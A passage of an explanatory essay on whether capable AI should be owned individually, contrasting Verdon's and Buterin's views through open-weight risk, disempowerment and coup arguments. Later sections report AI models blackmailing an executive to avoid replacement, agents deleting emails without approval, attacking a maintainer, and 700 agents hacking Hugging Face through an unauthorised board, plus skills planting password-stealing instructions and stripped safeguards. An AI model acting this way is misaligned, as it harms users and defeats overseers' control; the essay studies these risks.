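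Fable came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stopped more of the harmless requests made during routine programming. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models, a large amount of computing power for testing and research, and dedicated staff. Verdon told Hsu that the state and the AI laboratories should stay separate, but they were closer after this dispute than before it.

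If Marta is British, she lost her dinner-planning assistant because of a dispute between an American company and the American government over code unrelated to her use of it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, noted that the shutdown had affected British customers and brought up technological sovereignty and a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. In a briefing titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use AI. A model on Marta's own computer would have kept planning her dinners regardless of her nationality.

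This is good evidence for ownership, but Verdon drew a different lesson. He told Hsu that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by training a model for hacking. He also thought that equally capable rivals would have prevented the dispute, but DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Competition between companies gives customers little protection from a government that has authority over all of them.

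Verdon also said he agreed with the Trump administration on AI and thought its policy had been good so far. But in the June order, the government decided who could use a powerful AI, which is close to what his proposed right to compute is meant to prevent. As he describes it, that right covers private hardware, so it might not have protected Fable's customers.

### Who makes the computer, and who makes the model?

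A household with its own AI still depends on a chain of companies, and some parts of that chain have only one or a few major suppliers. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced processors, including the main AI chips in all three machines that Buterin tested. TSMC relies on a Dutch company, ASML, which is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make nearly all the memory. Extropic designs its own chips but would presumably need an outside factory to produce them, as Nvidia does.

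Depending on a company that makes chips is much less of a problem than depending on one that rents out an assistant. If TSMC stopped work tomorrow, Marta's laptop would still plan dinner, and she would have a problem only when it wore out. A company that rents her an assistant can withdraw it in an afternoon. But this advantage would shrink if chips could be switched off remotely. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location, so that the government could catch smugglers. Checking a chip's location is very different from switching it off, but a manufacturer that can do the first could more easily be made to add an off switch.

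The models come from few sources too, and the best open-weight ones are mostly Chinese. Since 2023, the Chinese government has required their developers' public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, even in downloaded copies. The following month the American company Perplexity fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 prompts to remove the censorship and released the result, which it could not have done with a model it only rented.

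But Perplexity knew which bias to look for. A bias that nobody has noticed, such as a preference about stock cubes, is much harder to remove, and Marta won't audit a trillion parameters to find it.

Developers can also stop publishing their models. Alibaba released many of its Qwen3 models as open weights but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, for its own service. Companies give away expensive models for business reasons, such as attracting customers to their cloud computing or undercutting a rival, and governments sometimes encourage them. Those reasons could disappear. Marta would keep the file she had, but it would fall further behind newer models every month, and having old models wouldn't give even a million households the means to train a new one. Verdon's decentralised world therefore depends on a handful of large organisations continuing to give models away, unless people find a way to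 pay for training collectively.

### One copy against a million

Even if everyone had the same model, some people would have more power because they could run far more copies of it. Verdon's own account of progress implies this, since he told Hsu that the rate of discovery depends on how many intelligent minds are running in parallel, each with some chance of a stroke of genius.

Suppose Marta has one copy of a model, which can make one serious attempt at a hard problem each day, and her supermarket has a million copies. The problem is to find a useful gap in consumer law, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Then

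expected successes per day = number of copies × chance of success per attempt

Marta should expect 0.0001 successes a day, which means waiting about 27 years. The supermarket should expect 100 on the first day.

The real difference would be smaller. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million attempts are much less useful than a million independent ones. The supermarket also has to divide its copies among all its customers. If it has five million customers, that is one copy for every five people, so Marta may have more intelligence on her side in a simple haggle over the price of flour. She is at a disadvantage in work that the supermarket can do once and use on everybody, such as finding the legal gap or working out how shoppers respond to discounts.

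Owners can pool their efforts too. If 10,000 households lent their machines to a consumer group, the group could expect about one success a day. It would still be well behind the supermarket, but it needs to find a given gap only once to warn everyone or ask Parliament to close it. So personal AI may do more to balance power if its owners organise. Verdon rarely talks about them doing so, and usually describes individuals and companies instead.

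Spreading models widely would narrow the gap in quality between Marta's AI and the supermarket's, which is the gap Verdon usually has in mind when he talks about an equilibrium of capabilities. Narrowing the gap in the number of copies each can run would also require spreading computers, and Verdon's answer is cheaper hardware. But if chips became 10,000 times more efficient, the supermarket could buy them too, and the ratio between its computing power and Marta's might not change. She would still be better off, because many useful jobs need only one good copy.

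### A small lead that grows

Buterin worries that even a slight lead can become overwhelming over time if growth is faster than exponential. Growth could be this fast if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner.

Take two developers whose capability is x, in some imaginary unit. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. With exponential growth, each one's capability rises at a rate proportional to what it already has:

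growth per year = 0.1 × x

Both grow, and the leader is always 10 per cent ahead. Now suppose that more capable AI also speeds up the rate of improvement, so that

growth per year = 0.1 × x²

The follower's capability after t years is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t), and the leader's is 1.1 ÷ (1 − 0.11t).

| Year | Follower | Leader | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
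| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

In both cases the follower is always about 11 months behind. This affects how to interpret the evidence on open-weight models, because researchers usually measure their lag behind the frontier in months. A steady lag of three or four months might look like the near equilibrium Verdon wants. But one would also see a steady lag in the years before the leader pulled decisively ahead, as the same few months came to contain more and more progress.

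The second formula can't hold for long, since it gives the leader infinite capability shortly after year nine. Something would run out before then, perhaps electricity, chips or ideas worth testing. The leader would probably hit such a limit first, and the follower could then catch up. Followers also copy the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers and training their models on its models' answers. So Buterin's argument depends on how long the fast growth lasts and whether a leader could use an 11-fold advantage to do something irreversible before that growth ended.

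If he's right, Verdon's advice could defeat its own purpose. Accelerating everything would bring on the period when small leads matter most, and households wouldn't yet be able to afford the graphics cards to run their own AI. Verdon could answer that slowing down is no safer if the leader slows down less than everyone else.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed d/acc in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed with e/acc that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought that some technologies make attack easier and others make defense easier, and that the balance between them affects what kind of society is possible. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, so the country could let its regions largely govern themselves. Where attack is easy, people tend to turn to a strong central power for protection.

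Buterin has used the "d" to mean decentralised and democratic as well as defensive. He wants faster progress on vaccines, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, and software that developers can prove is free of certain bugs. He also likes Community Notes, the system on X that attaches a correction to a misleading post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. None of these requires a central authority to decide who is dangerous. A local model that spotted scams for Marta would fit the list well, as long as the same kind of model didn't help scammers more than it helped people like her.

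E/acc would leave the choice of technologies to markets, whereas d/acc tries to favour some of them. Verdon's usual objection to planners applies here, since people are bad at guessing what an invention will be good for. For example, a language model's skill at finding software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. But markets reliably neglect some kinds of protection. If Marta pays for clean air in the school hall, every other family breathes it too, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

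Buterin and Verdon debated these questions on a podcast in March 2026, with Eddy Lazzarin of Andreessen's firm and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to its chapter list, about 18 minutes cover open source, open hardware and local intelligence, and about eight cover whether AI should slow down.

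Other statements by Buterin and Verdon suggest that they agree about much of the longer chapter. Both want capable open models that people can run on their own machines. Buterin asks for more on hardware, and argued in a 2025 essay for open, verifiable technology down to the chip, so that owners can check that it does what its maker says. A private model is of limited use if the processor it runs on can leak everything. Verdon has talked mainly about who may own computers and how efficient they are, and less about whether owners can inspect them.

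They disagree much more about slowing AI down. In January 2025 Buterin suggested building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, if AI seemed about to become catastrophically dangerous. He would start with milder measures, such as making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If those weren't enough, industrial-scale AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running, at least one of those bodies without military ties. The permission would apply to every chip or none, so the three bodies couldn't switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running.

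Buterin had only industrial equipment in mind, so Marta's laptop would be exempt. For those few years, she would have a larger share of the world's computing power than ever before. Someone who mainly wants equality could therefore find a lot to like in his pause, but Verdon wouldn't. He told Hsu that people who want to control AI would have to control "every ounce of compute" and everyone in a basement trying to build a computer. Buterin's plan needs less control than that, since frontier training takes an enormous data centre that is hard to hide. But Verdon has a good reason to fear the locks, because once factories put them in large machines, a later government might demand them in small ones.

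### Power that nobody seizes

Verdon usually fears that a particular person or group will seize control, such as a committee, a world government or a power-seeker who takes over Anthropic. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. They think that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they have always needed people to work, buy, fight and pay taxes. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, companies and states can manage without most of the population and have less reason to care what it wants.

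Each step could be sensible. A firm might replace its accountants because its competitors have, a government might let AI draft regulations because the old way takes years, and people might spend more time with AI-made entertainment because they like it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect these changes to reinforce each other. When companies depend less on workers, they have more money and more reason to lobby for rules that suit AI, and a government that depends less on voters' taxes has less reason to refuse.

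Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument that year in *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing AI to oil. In many oil-rich countries, the government gets its money from wells rather than from citizens' work, so it neglects schools and ignores protests. Suppose a government raises 90 per cent of its revenue from workers' taxes. If half the workers strike, it loses 45 per cent of its revenue. If workers provide only 10 per cent and data centres the rest, the same strike costs it 5 per cent.

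The comparison has well-known exceptions. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it shares the proceeds widely. Most pensioners don't work, but politicians pay close attention to them because they vote. Both examples suggest that institutions can keep protecting people who aren't economically necessary. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those institutions developed, and have so far survived, in societies that needed most people's work. Nobody knows how long they would last in a society that didn't.

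Drago and Laine are more hopeful about what a personal AI can do about this. They want to prevent catastrophes without concentrating control, spread AI that makes ordinary people more capable, and strengthen democracy. The second aim is close to Verdon's. They also have a commercial interest in it, because they later founded Workshop Labs, which builds personal models. If Marta's AI makes her good enough at catering to compete with a large firm, she still has an income and some bargaining power.

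But nobody will pay her merely for having a model that a million others can download. She would need something the others lack, such as customers who trust her or knowledge of what each local child can't eat. An AI that keeps learning, as Verdon wants, would be useful here because it could hold that knowledge in her own model, where a catering company can't easily take it and do without her. A rented assistant that she shares it with every day may learn enough to replace her.

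Kulveit and colleagues list among the possible remedies AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other AIs. A personal AI could be one, for instance by reading a 900-page planning proposal and objecting on a resident's behalf. But competition also pushes owners to hand over more decisions. If her neighbours' AIs answer the council within a second and hers waits for her approval, it will miss most of the negotiation. She may end up with a delegate that she hardly ever instructs. So Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports personal AI only if something, perhaps a rule that gives people time to reply, limits how fast everyone else's AI can act.

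### A coup without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A would-be dictator needs a lot of help, but soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak the plan or stay at home. AI could remove this obstacle. A leader might replace people with AIs that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few insiders might keep exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

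Marta's kitchen model would not stop an army of loyal machines. Wide ownership of capable AI would help a little, since people could use it to analyse propaganda, find evidence of a plot and organise resistance if the network stayed up. But the main danger comes from a few people controlling frontier models, and they would still control them even if everyone else owned older, smaller ones.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups share access to frontier models, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. This would decentralise AI among institutions, while Verdon also wants to decentralise it to individuals. A legislature, a court and a rival agency with access to the best model could check a president better than ten million households with last year's model. Verdon's wish for several companies at the frontier fits this advice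 well, but his wish for a model in every home would add much less protection against concentrated power.

Personal AI could even make a hidden loyalty more dangerous. If most households ran copies of one popular open-weight model, and its developer had secretly trained it to favour a particular party at a crucial moment, every copy would have the same loyalty. Open weights at least let people look for one. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for owners, but developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data private.

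### Who gains from acceleration?

Critics often say that e/acc is a philosophy for investors, and its proponents' business interests are consistent with that. Verdon sells chips, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and wants few rules for them. In August 2025, that firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light AI regulation. A movement that says regulation leads to tyranny is useful to people with such large financial interests in AI, whether or not they believe it.

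The hosts of the Buterin–Verdon debate had interests as well. One of its subjects was whether cryptocurrency technology could provide trust between people and AIs. Andreessen's firm, a16z, owns cryptocurrencies and discloses on the episode's page that it acts in its own financial interest as a token holder. Buterin co-founded Ethereum. Lazzarin has also recorded a separate episode arguing against a pause in AI. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the panel as neutral.

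Verdon and Andreessen reply that safety rules also serve the financial interests of companies that are already large. A rule that costs every company the same amount does favour large ones. If it costs $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Something similar happened after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites quickly cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent, while the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated.

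Fable's hidden limits support the accelerationists' argument better than most of their own examples do. Anthropic cited safety for a measure that would have hampered its competitors while its own researchers kept full use of the model. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, made this complaint at the time, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the episode strengthened the case that safety talk is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman reported. But both men were discussing a company's own policy, and a law could have stopped Anthropic from exempting itself.

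Large companies also often fight the rules that are supposed to favour them. OpenAI and Andreessen's firm both opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, which would be odd if they expected it to keep out new rivals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small companies. The AI law California did pass, in 2025, covers only developers that train models with enormous computing power, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It doesn't apply to Marta's fine-tuned recipes, or to a start-up that makes chips.

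## Is it safe for everyone to own a capable model?

California's law doesn't restrict Marta because her recipes are unlikely to hurt anyone outside her family. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including the few people who want to do serious harm. Models might also do things their owners don't want, and criminals might attack people like Marta through the AI that helps run their homes.

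### Files that nobody can take back

When a company discovers that a customer is misusing a rented model, it can close the account. In 2026 Anthropic said it had banned and reported the accounts of people who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had downloaded an open-weight model instead, its developer would probably never have found out, and could not have taken the file back.

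Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but owners can undo this training. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the American research institute RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the models it tested. Less skilled owners can download one of the thousands of copies on Hugging Face from which somebody has already removed them.

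Guerra's team also found the models quite comparable in capability to frontier models. In hacking, the AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. So when a closed model alarms people with its hacking, as Mythos did, defenders may have about half a year before anyone with enough hardware can run something similar without safeguards.

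The evidence on biology is harder to interpret, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people carry out an attack. Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. An attacker must also obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models have become better at answering biology questions but still struggled in the institute's tests to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) from start to finish.

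In 2025 the research group Active Site tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. It gave 153 of them eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use leading AI models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and models have improved a great deal since, so the result is reassuring mainly about the models available in 2025.

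Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, to estimate the worst an owner could do with the weights. The copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level, and added little to what other open models could do. This is a sensible test, because safeguards that an owner can remove shouldn't count for much in a decision to publish.

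So far, criminals seem to use rented, closed models more than open ones they can run themselves. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models. But misuse of open models may be undercounted, because AI companies monitor their own services and publish what they find, while nobody keeps similar records for models run on laptops. Closed models' safeguards also fail. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for help with combat and explosives. The risks of open models should therefore be compared with those of closed models whose safeguards are imperfect.

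### Leaving out the dangerous pages

A developer could also keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without the documents that an automatic filter had linked to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

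The filtered models did much worse on tests of dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. When the researchers then trained them on the missing material, the safeguard still held after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier kinds of safeguard had failed after less than a tenth as much training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its input, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have the relevant documents.

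Anthropic got a smaller effect that year when it filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data. Its model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost about a third of its margin over guessing. Both projects used small models, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

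Filtering wouldn't make a model less useful to Marta, who doesn't need to know about anthrax to make dumplings. It would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, because the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine, as Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times. Hacking would be very hard to filter out, because finding mistakes in code takes much the same knowledge as writing code well.

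### Does an AI have to want anything?

Verdon answers worries about losing control of AI by saying, as he did to Hsu, that today's stateless models have "little to no interest in self-persistence".

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and the models may have been imitating fictional characters, but a real executive would still have received the threat. The models were also stateless, the kind that Verdon finds reassuring.

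An AI can also cause trouble without any interest in its own survival. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. OpenClaw is a free program that lets an AI model act on its owner's computer. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation. The condensed record left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a free charting library, rejected some code from another OpenClaw agent. The agent published a blog post attacking his character, apparently without its owner telling it to.

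In a much larger case, OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Irish Times reported that 700 agents had worked together on the hack through an unauthorised message board. If so, it hardly matters that each agent was stateless, because the board could serve as their shared memory.

Verdon also argues that fearing doom helps to bring it about, and there is some evidence that he is right about language models. They learn from what people write, including decades of stories about murderous machines. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AIs behave. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs made the models misbehave more in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Part of the effect survived later training.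 This supports Verdon's claim better than his advice to stop thinking about doom, since the researchers found a possible remedy by studying misbehaving AI, which they did because it worried them.

Verdon told Fridman that he asks doomers to list the events that would lead to extinction and give each one a probability. He says their chains very often include a step that is highly unlikely or physically impossible. The request is fair, but the risk grows if there are many unlikely chains. If a disaster requires five events, each with a 50 per cent chance, that route has a probability of about 3 per cent. With ten such independent routes, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 27 per cent. Verdon's own fear, that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else, also requires a long chain of events, yet he considers it much more likely than the doomers' scenarios.

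If a model turns out to be dangerous, ownership makes it harder to stop. Anthropic cut off every Fable user on the evening it received the government's order. This hurt users like Marta, but the ability to do it would be very useful in an emergency. The developer of an open-weight model could only ask a million owners to delete their copies, and some would refuse. For now, the problem is limited because most home computers are too weak to run the most dangerous models, but Verdon hopes to make home computers more powerful.

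### Recipes that steal passwords

An AI that reads Marta's email and pays for her shopping is an attractive target. Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills", written instructions that tell the agent how to do a particular job and often come with small programs. Marta might install one that compares supermarket prices. If its author also included an instruction to send her saved passwords to a stranger, the agent might follow it.

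In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin quoted a finding that roughly 15 per cent of skills contained malicious instructions. The figure seems to come from a press release by Gen (2026), the company behind Norton antivirus software, which reported malicious instructions in "nearly 15%" of the skills its researchers had seen. Gen didn't say there how many skills they had seen or how they judged them, and it was advertising its new tool for scanning skills.

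Other counts vary widely. The Hacker News (2026) reported on an audit of ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, by the company Koi Security. Snyk (2026), another security company, and *ClawdPwned*, an academic study, looked at similar numbers of skills and found far fewer malicious ones than Koi did.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen | Not stated | Not stated | Nearly 15% |
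| Koi Security, in The Hacker News | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 2% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 2% |

The differences probably come partly from definitions. Snyk confirmed that 76 skills were malicious but found critical security problems in 13.4 per cent, which is close to Gen's figure. Marta could lose money whether someone steals a password or carelessly leaves it exposed. Automatic scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of them on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38 per cent.

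Even at the low estimate, the risk is considerable for anyone who installs a lot of skills. If Marta picked ten at random, her chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 18 per cent if 2 per cent of skills were malicious, and 80 per cent if 15 per cent were. Most people don't pick at random. Xiong and Zhang found that a tenth of the skills received almost half the downloads. Choosing popular skills might help, but attackers can make malicious ones look popular. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign that put at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub and inflated their download counts and ratings. Twelve accounts published them all, and one of those accounts published 677. To publish a skill, an account only had to be more than a week old and supply a text file.

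Running the model at home doesn't help prevent this, and it may give the malicious program easier access to Marta's files. A company that runs an assistant for millions of people can employ security staff and remove a bad skill for everyone at once. Marta would have to do that work herself or rely on volunteers.

Buterin would require both a person and a model to approve risky actions, because he hopes they make different mistakes. If each misses one scam in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. When he tested his own set-up with a request that looked like a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second. He would let an agent spend up to about $100 a day without asking. His advice is good for Marta too, although she might soon start approving requests without reading them. *ClawdPwned* recommends that each skill declare what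 it needs access to, as phone apps do, so that a price-comparison skill could never read her passwords.

### Good AI against bad AI

Bayeslord's case for spreading models early and Verdon's case for answering harmful AI with better AI both assume that defenders can keep up with attackers. There is some reason to think they eventually can in software. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

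A simple version of their argument supposes that a program has 100 security holes, and that an attacker and a defender each find any given hole with probability *p*. The attacker can use the holes that the defender has missed, so

usable holes = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a hole | Holes the attacker finds | Holes the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
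| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

As everyone's AI improves, the program first becomes less safe and then much safer. Even in the last row, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the attacker has at least one usable hole, and one may be enough. The formula also assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. A large company might do so overnight, but Marta's internet router may never receive another update.

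The hack of Hugging Face gives Verdon some support. CBS News reports that when the company's staff tried to investigate, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged governments not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that he doubted open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have a financial interest, since some of the companies that signed the letter profit when people use open models and Anthropic profits when they don't.

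Defence is much slower in biology than in software. A programmer can copy a software fix to a billion machines for almost nothing, but vaccines need factories, refrigerators and people willing to have the injection. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first mass vaccinations with a fully tested vaccine began that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but the virus spread around the world in the meantime. Millions of personal models could give good advice in a pandemic, but they couldn't manufacture a vaccine.

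Attackers also find biology difficult, which is one reason biological attacks have been rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Optimists can take this failure as evidence that physical work is the real obstacle, while pessimists suspect that the cult lacked the kind of expert advice a very good model could give. AI is also getting better at some of the design work. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions new viruses that scientists have designed with AI, although these infect only bacteria.

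The market pressure that Verdon relies on gives companies a strong reason to fix an agent that deletes people's email. It doesn't help when a customer wants to hurt people, because a model that does what he asks is the product he wants.

### The black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument for worrying about this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, but Bostrom thought this was partly luck. If it did draw one, people couldn't uninvent the technology.

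Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. A real bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation, but physicists didn't know that before they did the research. If it had been easy, cities could hardly have survived, because among millions of people there would always be a few willing to destroy one. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crime and cooperating globally.

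The same reasoning applies to models in private hands:

expected attacks per year = owners × share who would try × chance of success

Suppose a billion people own a capable model and 100 of them, or one in 10 million, would try to kill as many people as possible. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, there will be about one successful attack a century. If better models raise the chance to 1 in 100, there will be about one a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it isn't enough that nearly all owners are like Marta.

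Bostrom did not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. His argument is about technology in general, and a closed model could be just as disastrous if it helped scientists discover a weapon that is easy to make. But if such a weapon is possible, wide ownership of capable AI would probably help somebody find it sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

### Verdon against Leahy

In early 2024 Verdon debated these questions with Connor Leahy on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Leahy ran the AI safety company Conjecture and wanted strict limits on AGI development. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, which published some of the first large open-weight language models, so he knew the case for openness well.

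The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of e/acc, took detailed notes. He was surprised by how similarly Verdon and Leahy saw the world, and thought a few differences between them led to opposite decisions. He also found Verdon far more reasonable than his Twitter persona, Beff Jezos. Verdon conceded that energy and growth were not the only things he ultimately valued. But Mowshowitz complained that Verdon kept moving between modest, easily defended claims and much stronger ones. He thought several of Verdon's questions to Leahy were excellent and had no good answers yet.

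Leahy argued that a society has to limit competition. He said people can settle disputes with words because they have agreed not to use violence on each other and the state will use force on anyone who breaks that agreement. Verdon later presented this argument on Twitter as a call for violence. Mowshowitz considered the accusation nonsense, though he thought Leahy had been unwise to bring up force at all.

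Leahy and Verdon disagreed most about which mistake would be harder to undo. Leahy worries that people will get only one chance to get a sufficiently powerful AI right, so limits must be in place first. Verdon worries that any authority strong enough to impose those limits would be impossible to remove. Both worries deserve to be taken seriously, and a society that guarded against only one would run a large risk from the other.

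### Would a ban need a camera in every kitchen?

Hsu argued to Verdon that a ban on powerful AI would need a world government, because if most countries stopped building it and Singapore carried on, Singapore would win. Hsu added that whoever ran that government would control everyone else. Verdon agreed, and said such a government would have to ban whole branches of knowledge. Hsu compared this to the universe of the novel *Dune*, where people who build thinking machines face the death penalty.

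Bostrom described what thorough prevention might involve. In his example, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and software watches for signs that the wearer is making a weapon. He warned that a tyrant could abuse such a system, but he considered it because he thought the alternatives might be even worse if there were a weapon that was easy to make.

A limit on the largest training runs would be much less intrusive at first, because those runs need enormous data centres, but it would have to tighten over time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take two or three in eight years. A ban would probably slow the research behind this trend, but Verdon is right that permanent prevention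 would eventually mean monitoring small computers.

His argument is much weaker against rules on publishing new models. Only a few dozen organisations can train anything close to the frontier, and a government can require them to test a model before they release the weights. It can do this without looking inside Marta's house. The European Union's AI Act already exempts most open-weight models from some of its duties but makes developers of the most powerful ones assess them for serious risks. One country's rules can't cover every model, since many of the best open ones are Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

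Fridman read Verdon four proposals from a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers: independent audits of AI laboratories, a third of AI research funding for safety, compulsory precautions when a model is found to have dangerous abilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the share of funding arbitrary and expected auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that products were reliable. He supports liability, but didn't directly address the compulsory precautions. Liability works best on people who have something to lose and could pay for the damage they cause, which nobody could do after a pandemic.

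Governments can also make attacks harder without restricting models. RAND recommends four layers of protection against biological attacks: controlling access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for early signs of misuse, and being able to respond quickly and identify the attacker. If each layer independently stopped 80 per cent of attempts, fewer than 2 in 1,000 would get through all four. If open weights made the first layer useless, 8 in 1,000 would get through the other three. That fivefold increase is serious, but far more attempts would succeed if the model's refusals were the only protection.

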